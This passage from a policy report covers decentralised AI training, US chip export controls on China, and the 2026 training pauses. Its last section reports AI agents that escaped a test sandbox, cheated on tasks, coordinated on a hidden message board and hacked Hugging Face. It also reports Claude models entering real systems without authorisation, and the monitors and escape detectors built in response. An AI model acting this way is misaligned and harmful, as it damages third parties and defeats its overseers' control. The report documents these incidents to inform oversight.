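| Exchange at every step | 144 GB | 3.2 hours | 40 seconds | 0.3 per cent |
| Exchange every 30 steps | 144 GB | 3.2 hours | 20 minutes | 9 per cent |
| Exchange every 30 steps, compressed 146 times | 1 GB | 80 seconds | 20 minutes | 94 per cent |

The real figures were probably less favourable. Lidin and colleagues' settings compress the data by a factor of 146 only if the uncompressed numbers have 32 bits, so each site's changes would have come to about 2 gigabytes. Each site also had to download the changes from up to 19 others. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second, but at that speed the downloads alone should have taken about ten minutes. Even with ten-minute downloads,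 the chips would have spent around 60 per cent of their time computing, which is enough to make the method practical.

### What the public runs have produced

The table lists the main pre-training runs over the internet, with training compute calculated from the formula C = 6ND.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | How far below 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1,700 times |
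| Consilience (first run) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 350 times |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 210 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,900 times |

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 42 days on up to 112 H100 chips in North America, Europe and Asia. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sites worked independently for about 38 minutes between exchanges of data. The chips spent 96 per cent of their time computing when all the sites were in the United States, and 83 per cent when they were on three continents. The network coped with computers joining and leaving one at a time, but when four of twelve dropped out at once, the team had to go back to a saved copy of the model.

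On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 per cent. Meta's first Llama models, which were trained on about as much text, scored 35.1 per cent with 7 billion parameters and 46.9 per cent with 13 billion. Jaghouar and colleagues say their model lags behind the state of the art because other models were trained on ten times as many tokens. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1's general capability at about the level of a small Alibaba model trained with similar compute around the same time. This suggests that the lack of compute held INTELLECT-1 back more than the slow links did.

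Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the method works for larger models. At least 70 participants contributed, with no more than 20 in any one round. Participation was open to anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are a generation newer than the H100. The software checked whether each participant's changes improved the model's predictions, and a blockchain network paid those whose changes did.

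On MMLU, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent, slightly above two models of similar size trained in ordinary clusters, Llama 2 70B (65.6) and K2 (65.5). On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, below Llama 2 70B (84.3) and K2 (82.9). The earlier Consilience model scored 24.2 on MMLU, about the same as guessing among four answers. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differ in their data and training methods as well as in where the chips were. Llama 2 was also almost three years old by then, so Covenant-72B was a long way behind the best models of 2026.

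DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Pluralis Research avoided this by dividing its model's layers into seven stages, so each computer needed to hold only one. Avraham and colleagues report that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained the model in 40 days. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. The network processed 63 per cent as many tokens as H100 chips in a data centre would have with the same computing power. Hobbyists can therefore take part in such a run, although this one was about one-eighteenth the size of Covenant's.

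### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Distributed training may suit reinforcement learning better than pre-training, because during reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time attempting tasks. Many computers can make these attempts separately, each using a slightly out-of-date copy of the model, and send back text and scores instead of gradients.

Prime Intellect tried this with INTELLECT-2, a model of 32 billion parameters. The paper *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the training as the first large reinforcement learning run on a global network that anyone could join. Epoch AI says the team coordinated more than 800 computers and started from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they do not know whether the distributed method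 was the cause. Prime Intellect later trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster.

### Large companies with several sites

Google wants to use these methods to connect its own data centres. In the original DiLoCo, every site waits for the slowest one at each exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without this wait. Each site sends pieces of its model in the background to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived and continues without any site that has broken down.

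Models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on tests as models trained in the ordinary way. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that often failed, the system did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that could continue without the broken chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work (Douillard 2026), adds that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Those links are at least 20 times faster than the 100-megabit connection in the calculation above, so the experiment is only weak evidence about what small sites could do.

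Kryś and colleagues would call Google's approach "distributed" training because one company coordinates it. They reserve "decentralised" for runs in which a community pools its computers without a central coordinator. The distinction matters because the motives differ. Large companies spread training across several sites because they struggle to get enough electricity at one. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, in more than one data centre.

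Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. The sites would draw an average of more than 800 megawatts each, about two-thirds as much as one of the world's largest aluminium smelters, so a regulator could easily find them.

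### What the 200-fold gap means

Covenant-72B used about 200 times less compute than California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so it does not prove that a model above the threshold could be trained this way. Training one would mostly require more hardware. Figures from Lidin and colleagues imply that 20 participants together performed about 8 × 10^16 useful FLOP per second. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about four years and 10^26 about forty. Reaching 10^26 in a year would take 40 times as many participants, plus more to offset the losses from adding sites.

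Internet connections could probably support a larger training run than Covenant-72B. Its organisers capped the number of contributors at 20, and the chips still spent most of their time computing. Epoch AI thinks developers could combine existing techniques to train much larger models over the internet, though nobody has tested all of them together or at scale. The public record also covers only groups that wanted publicity. The gap will also matter less as algorithms improve. At the sixfold rate of progress, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match today's 10^26 FLOP models in about three years.

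Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the largest ordinary runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. They would cross a fixed legal threshold much sooner. Starting from Covenant-72B in March 2026 and growing twentyfold a year, internet runs would pass 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 and 10^26 FLOP around the end of that year.

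However, growth seems to have slowed. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs up to the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B falls within that range, and Pluralis-8B, published four months later, was much smaller.

Epoch AI looked at two older networks to judge how large such runs could become. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. Over 100 days, that would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the training compute of GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues warn that the same computers would probably achieve less in AI training, because simulating proteins is a very different kind of work. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that the same money could build an AI data centre that could carry out a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

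Bitcoin miners bought that equipment because it earns them money. An AI network would need a similar incentive, and a model that anyone can download for free is hard to sell. Pluralis's approach is to prevent any contributor from holding the whole model, so the group could charge for its use. Unless something like this succeeds, Folding@home is a better comparison than Bitcoin, and it suggests a ceiling between the European and American thresholds. Epoch AI does not expect internet training runs to catch up with the frontier this decade.

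### What regulators could lose

Kryś and colleagues describe four ways in which these methods could weaken control over AI:

- **Proliferation.** More people could build advanced models by pooling their hardware, even if companies stopped publishing open-weight ones.
- **Shutdown.** Running an open-weight model for many users still takes a cluster that the authorities can switch off. A network with no central point might leave them nothing to switch off.
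- **Structuring.** A developer could divide a run among several cloud companies, so that none of them sees a job large enough to report. The name comes from splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules.
- **Detection.** Governments now find large runs by their buildings and power supplies. Many small sites would be harder to notice.

The last of these is the most serious for a training limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and warns that governments could become unable to detect frontier training runs within a decade if distributed training keeps growing. That growth may not continue, given how far distributed runs are behind the frontier.

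Splitting a training run across sites does not exempt it from the law, since the European and Californian thresholds count a model's total compute wherever the chips are. It may be harder to say who is responsible for meeting the legal requirements when 70 or 330 strangers have trained a model together. So far there has always been an obvious candidate. Pluralis, for example, ran the program that admitted contributors and assigned them their work. Kryś and colleagues said in 2025 that no training network had yet become fully decentralised, although that is a stated goal.

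They also point out that these methods change how developers can use chips but don't reduce the number needed. Large companies can adopt the same improvements, so a small developer is unlikely to overtake them this way.

### Who could afford each level

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulates training on clusters too small to require registration under one proposed treaty. Rahman estimates that the hardware needed to pass 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP this way would cost about $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion, but the simulation extrapolates far beyond any published run. The table compares those figures with the cost of renting chips for an ordinary run at Heim and Koessler's prices, though the two are not strictly comparable because an owner can reuse or resell the hardware.

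| Training compute | Renting chips for an ordinary run | Buying hardware for many small sites | Who could afford the small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $700,000 | $1.6 million | Start-ups, university groups, rich individuals, some criminal groups |
| 10^25 FLOP | $7 million | $31 million | Well-funded start-ups, larger companies, most governments |
| 10^26 FLOP | $70 million | $3.8 billion | The largest technology companies and the richest governments |

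At the lowest level, cost would not stop many people, but few would have a reason to train a model when they can download a better one. At 10^25 FLOP, a start-up could plausibly afford to avoid the European rules this way, but it would have to spend tens of millions of dollars and accept a weaker model to escape some testing and paperwork.

Complying with California's law would cost a tiny fraction of $3.8 billion, so a company with that much to spend could build an ordinary data centre and comply. Only a training cap would give it a strong reason to train without a large data centre. Even then, it would have to hide billions of dollars of spending from its auditors and investors. A government that had decided to break a treaty could hide the spending more easily, so the most plausible evader at 10^26 FLOP is a state.

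## What have chip export controls shown about restricting compute?

American export controls have made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese AI developers but have not stopped them from training strong models. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, which is the largest real attempt so far to limit anyone's compute. The results are the best available evidence on whether developers can cheaply get around limits on compute.

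The controls exist to give the United States an advantage over China, not to make AI safer, and none of them limits what an American company may train. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the controls, presented its 2023 update as a response to China's military modernisation (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). The policy also helps American laboratories keep their lead, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

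Under export controls, Chinese developers can still distil the stronger models that American companies keep building. A limit on all developers would hold those American models back too, so it might slow progress more than the controls have. Enforcement also differs, because the Chinese government has no wish to help enforce American rules, whereas California can sue a company that breaks Californian law. But the United States starts with an unusual advantage, because China is at least ten years behind it in making the best chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

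### From selling chips to renting them out

BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes the rules of 7 October 2022 as covering advanced chips and the computers that contain them. A year later BIS extended them to chips sent to other countries for companies headquartered in China. BIS announced further controls in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) to make it harder for China to produce such chips itself.

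The export controls governed who could receive a chip, but left it unclear whether a Chinese company could rent one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the US Bureau of Industry and Security that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Data centres in Southeast Asia bought Nvidia chips legally and rented them to Chinese firms. An investor told AFP, in a report carried by The Korea Times, that chips could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

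The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS instead told suppliers to treat model training for a Chinese company as a warning sign of possible military use.

In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. The H200 is less powerful than Nvidia's newest chips. An independent laboratory must review every shipment, and sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The American government also takes 25 per cent of the sales revenue, so it has a financial interest in approving sales that a safety regulator would not normally have.

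### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives companies from China, or from another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

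A chip's rating is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s exceed the threshold.

This is a low threshold. At the speed Meta achieved training Llama 3.1, 758 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The same chips could still repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, in roughly four months. BIS counts digitally linked data centres together, so a developer can't avoid the rule just by splitting a larger run across several small sites.

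Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the operator refuses to say, BIS presumes the supplier knew the answer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, with exceptions for some buyers.

The rule has several gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm may still rent chips there. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, points to an exemption that BIS could interpret broadly, for systems that only recommend content, such as short-video feeds. BIS will also decide applications case by case and has not said what it will consider.

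BIS's legal authority over rented compute is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it that authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. According to National Law Review, BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023.

Companies reacted quickly. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The article also says Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for access to chips in Indonesia. Under guidance issued on 1 December, some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship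 Chinese SI models* (2026).

Whether BIS will enforce the rule is unclear. The bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it. ChinaTalk reports that a week after the rule came out, President Trump persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, who had stepped down during a scandal over chips diverted to China.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because researchers count different things. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports figures from two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for Progress. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* describes a study by Epoch AI, which counts in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Tom's Hardware's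 *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* covers an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Estimate by | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 |
| Institute for Progress | Chips smuggled in 2026 (forecast) | 276,000 |
| Epoch AI | Computing power smuggled up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
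| SemiAnalysis | Restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China | 1.5 gigawatts, or about 1.5 to 2.1 million chips |

Epoch AI's range is wide because Epoch had to assume how much smuggling goes undetected and how much suspicious cargo reached China. SemiAnalysis gave only a figure for electrical power. Tom's Hardware converted it to a number of chips by dividing by each chip's rated power, which gives 2.1 million if all were H200s at 700 watts and 1.5 million if all were B200s at 1,000 watts.

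Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, and says recent court cases involve less than half of one per cent of its controlled products. But court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors have found, so Nvidia's figure is better understood as a minimum. Even so, the cases can be large. In one, American prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in 2025.

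Smuggled chips seem to make up a substantial part of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) added up the chips that China had bought legally, smuggled, made itself or rented abroad, and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation, based on how many chips Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, gave nearly the same total, but ChinaTalk is confident of the number only to within a factor of ten. If this estimate and Epoch AI's are both about right, smuggling supplied roughly a quarter of the total.

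### Rented chips

In a newer model from November 2026, ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute that Chinese companies could use to train their most advanced models. The rented chips are equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, roughly as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative. They imply a Chinese total of around 6 million H100-equivalents, twice the April estimate, and new chips probably explain only part of the increase.

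The Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba applied for permission to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the rented supply. BIS returned the applications without a decision. The applications are good evidence that the controls restrict access to chips, since the companies would probably not have applied if they could get that many some other way.

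But Chinese companies still have far more chips than one training run requires. At Meta's speed, 1.2 million H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days. If the new rule took away nine-tenths of them, the rest would need 24 days. No single developer could use them all, because they belong to many owners and are often busy running models for users. Still, controls can greatly reduce a country's computing power while leaving plenty for individual runs above the legal thresholds. Partial enforcement is enough to slow developers down, but to prevent every such run, a government would have to stop almost all of the leakage.

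### Where Moonshot trained Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which caused alarm in Silicon Valley. Within days Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused the company of using banned chips. He wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Kratsios cited American intelligence, which outsiders can't check. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations entirely baseless (MGR Online, *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี*, 2026).

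Some later accounts leave out his "likely". Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Hindustan Times the White House had said that Moonshot used servers in Thailand to train K3.

Independent evidence supports part of the accusation. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the published parameters of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The way a developer configures its chips leaves traces in a model's parameters. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that DePue found signs of Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, in K3 and in DeepSeek's V4 models. These signs don't show whether the developers also used other chips, or where the Blackwell chips were. They might have been in a foreign data centre that had bought them legally.

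The technology news site The Information gives a somewhat different account. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, which summarises it, Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because none of them had enough Blackwell chips on its own, and its engineers tuned the network between the separate data centres. This is compatible with Kratsios's claim, since the company may have used chips in several places.

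If Moonshot bought servers with banned chips, it clearly broke American rules. If it rented them in Thailand, the rules were unclear, at least until BIS reinterpreted them in November. On either account, K3 suggests that developers can get restricted chips, and is poor evidence that they can build such a model without them.

### Shortages

Employees of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that their research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked compute, according to Hindustan Times. In mid-November DeepSeek began to restrict its chatbot to free up chips for training. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of releasing K3.

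Export controls aren't the only cause of Chinese companies' shortage of computing power. A popular new product can overwhelm any company's servers. Chinese policy also contributes, because Beijing has discouraged companies from using the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, and is reportedly reluctant to let them buy the H200.

American efforts to block distillation also make it harder to judge the effect of chip controls. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai (Zhipu) did not release its next flagship model in November as planned. A person familiar with the matter blamed better defences against distillation for part of the delay, and said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking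 distillation affects smaller updates sooner, while limits on rented compute mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

Chinese-made chips cannot yet fill the gap. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want. A large share of Huawei's chips are in one of China's biggest data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the United States. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek has since tried again to train on Huawei chips with its next flagship model, V5.

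### How many months the controls add

ChinaTalk estimates the effect of the November rule in "months of compute delay", meaning how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of computing power than they would have without the rule. Its model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including those abroad. For every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month. If the effect is proportional, stopping half would add somewhat more than five months to the American lead. The largest unknown in the model is how much rented compute the rule will stop, which accounts for about half the spread in the results.

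A delay in compute causes a shorter delay in capability, because methods keep improving in the meantime. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year. A developer that is five months behind in compute has about half as much as it would otherwise have had, since 5^(5/12) ≈ 2. But compute and methods together improve thirtyfold a year, so the time to make up a factor of two is

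t = ln 2 / ln 30 ≈ 0.2 years,

or about two and a half months. This assumes that the developer finds better methods as fast as before, though it would have less compute for experiments. Distillation could shorten the delay further. ChinaTalk makes the point that serving a distilled model to many users still takes chips, so the controls could limit how widely Chinese companies use a model even if they barely delayed its creation.

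The effect of all the controls since 2022 is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. The Institute for Progress calculated that if the United States had banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and prevented all smuggling, it would have gained 31 times as much AI computing power as China that year. This indicates how strict controls could become, but it doesn't measure how much existing controls have delayed Chinese AI, since American companies would have bought more chips than Chinese companies even without controls.

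### Do strong Chinese models prove that restriction fails?

*China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in Hindustan Times, criticised chip export controls. It cited GLM-4.5, a model that Z.ai released about six months after the United States sanctioned the company, and emphasised that the model ran on only eight Nvidia H20 chips. But running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and the H20 is an American chip. The article also claimed that Huawei was quickly filling the gap left by the controls, but Huawei's production problems have since contradicted this.

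The critics have a better argument about the long run. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, Pak (2026) interviewed Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, who thinks the controls slow Chinese AI companies but leave the whole Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. If those chipmakers catch up, the United States will no longer be able to restrict China's compute, and the controls will have contributed to that. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, agrees that the pressure could speed up Chinese chip development, but thinks "it is going to take a while", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times.

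Supporters of the controls cite the chip shortages and the gap between Chinese and American models. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about three months behind the best closed ones in 2025. That gap alone is weak evidence that the controls worked, because American companies also had more money and an earlier start. The engineers' statements are stronger evidence because they directly link slower research to a lack of chips.

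Much of the disagreement arises because "restriction fails" can mean either that Chinese developers don't need the restricted chips or that they get them anyway. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger. DeepSeek has shown that good engineering can save a lot of compute, but DePue's analysis suggests that it too went on to use Blackwell chips. Moonshot would have had little reason to link separate data centres if older chips had been nearly as good, and it is already looking for more Blackwell chips to train K3's successor.

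On present evidence, the controls have met the second condition only in part. Developers can get round them, but they have to pay more, wait longer and do additional engineering. Expansión cites a *Financial Times* report that black-market prices for the chips doubled within a few months in 2026. For a company, this burden is much greater than that of complying with a compute threshold, so few would take it on merely to avoid reports and tests. But a government that thinks its security depends on AI might accept it willingly.

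### What 2027 could show

The November rule creates something like a natural experiment, because some Chinese developers depend on foreign data centres more than others. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on these most, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. If restricting compute slows development, those two should fall behind their Chinese competitors.

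| Evidence | Expected if restriction fails | Expected if restriction slows development | Known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's major releases | One every six months, as before | One a year or fewer | Moonshot expects 12 months or more if it loses all foreign compute |
| Moonshot and Alibaba compared with other Chinese developers | Similar progress | Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind | Too early to tell |
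| Flagship models trained mainly on Chinese chips | As good as those trained on Nvidia chips, and on time | Later or weaker | DeepSeek has been training V5 on Huawei chips |
| Price of restricted chips in China | Close to the price elsewhere | Much higher than elsewhere | Black-market prices have doubled |

An advantage of comparing Chinese developers with one another, rather than China with the United States, is that they have the same government, the same domestic chip supply and similar access to engineers. American companies' improved ability to block distillation would also distort the comparison less, if it affects the Chinese developers about equally. It may not, though The Business Times reports that safeguards against distillation have slowed both Moonshot and Z.ai.

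At its old pace, Moonshot would release its next flagship model, Kimi K4, around January 2027, before the deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese customers. A release on that schedule would therefore be little evidence of the rule's effect, and the pace of releases over the rest of the year will be more informative. One person familiar with Moonshot's operations expects K4 around the middle of 2027 if the company loses its foreign compute.

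Researchers would also need to know how strictly BIS applies the rule. If the bureau grants most licences, or interprets the exemption for recommendation systems broadly, Chinese developers could continue at full speed because the rule was not restricting them. The most useful figures would be the number of licences BIS approves and the amount of computing power that Chinese companies still rent. The rented amount should be fairly easy to follow, because three data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94 per cent of the foreign capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

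## What did the training pauses of 2026 change?

In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop its most advanced training for six months, but no major laboratory did. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their training for days or weeks after their models broke into other organisations' computers. The pauses gave engineers time to find and fix security faults. But a similar fault appeared at OpenAI about three weeks after it restarted its largest run, and other developers seem to have continued training as before.

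### From the open letter to the dropped pledge

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from new technology, published the letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter contained no FLOP figure or test for which models were more powerful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. No government imposed a moratorium, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

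Anthropic instead promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this promise in February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Its new policy sets public safety goals and calls for a risk report every three to six months, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments. When it paused some training that summer, it alone decided how much to stop and for how long.

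### An attack by a model nobody planned to release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks, each a separate copy of a model, found a way onto the internet and looked for answers in other companies' systems. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of the attack came from a research model meant only for internal use, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

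The agents shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they kept going because published material about the test indicated that the grader also checked the method. OpenAI's grader did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

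OpenAI missed several warnings. An agent first gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May, during training, and one team noticed such behaviour that month. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal system, and security staff rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been using it for. After testing resumed, the agents soon had a new message board. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own models. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

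All of this happened before release, so a rule that applies only at release would not have covered it. A limit on training applies earlier, but that alone might not have helped. California's law, which covers internal use, had already been in force for six months. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which its customers were already using, so both would probably have fallen on the same side of a compute threshold. How OpenAI ran a model mattered much more than its scale. In later tests, the tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT service, neither of which changes a model's training compute.

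### What stopped, and for how long

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | The same | One very large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run itself, under new security rules |
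| Anthropic, August | Claude models' unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, and hacking tests of unreleased models | Several weeks for the training | Most training and the tests, by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | At most 11 days | Training without internet access, on 1 October |
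| Anthropic, November | None: a higher standard chosen in advance | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | Nothing yet, with a start planned for January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the repairs the company made in the summer. Immediately after the attack, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each kind of work resume once it met stricter rules. It separated risky work from the internet more thoroughly, so that one breach should no longer be enough to reach it. OpenAI also extended its monitors to all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is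 a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute of the work it covers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. If the hold on the largest run began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack, it lasted about five and a half weeks.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that an outside tester left internet access open by mistake, and Claude models that had been told they had no access used it to get into real systems. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported unauthorised actions by another Claude model, which it had deliberately given internet access. Anthropic responded with a program that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person. It built a modified version for reinforcement learning,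 because an ordinary monitor might teach the model to avoid detection. At the end of August, some high-risk training tasks were still on hold awaiting staff review.

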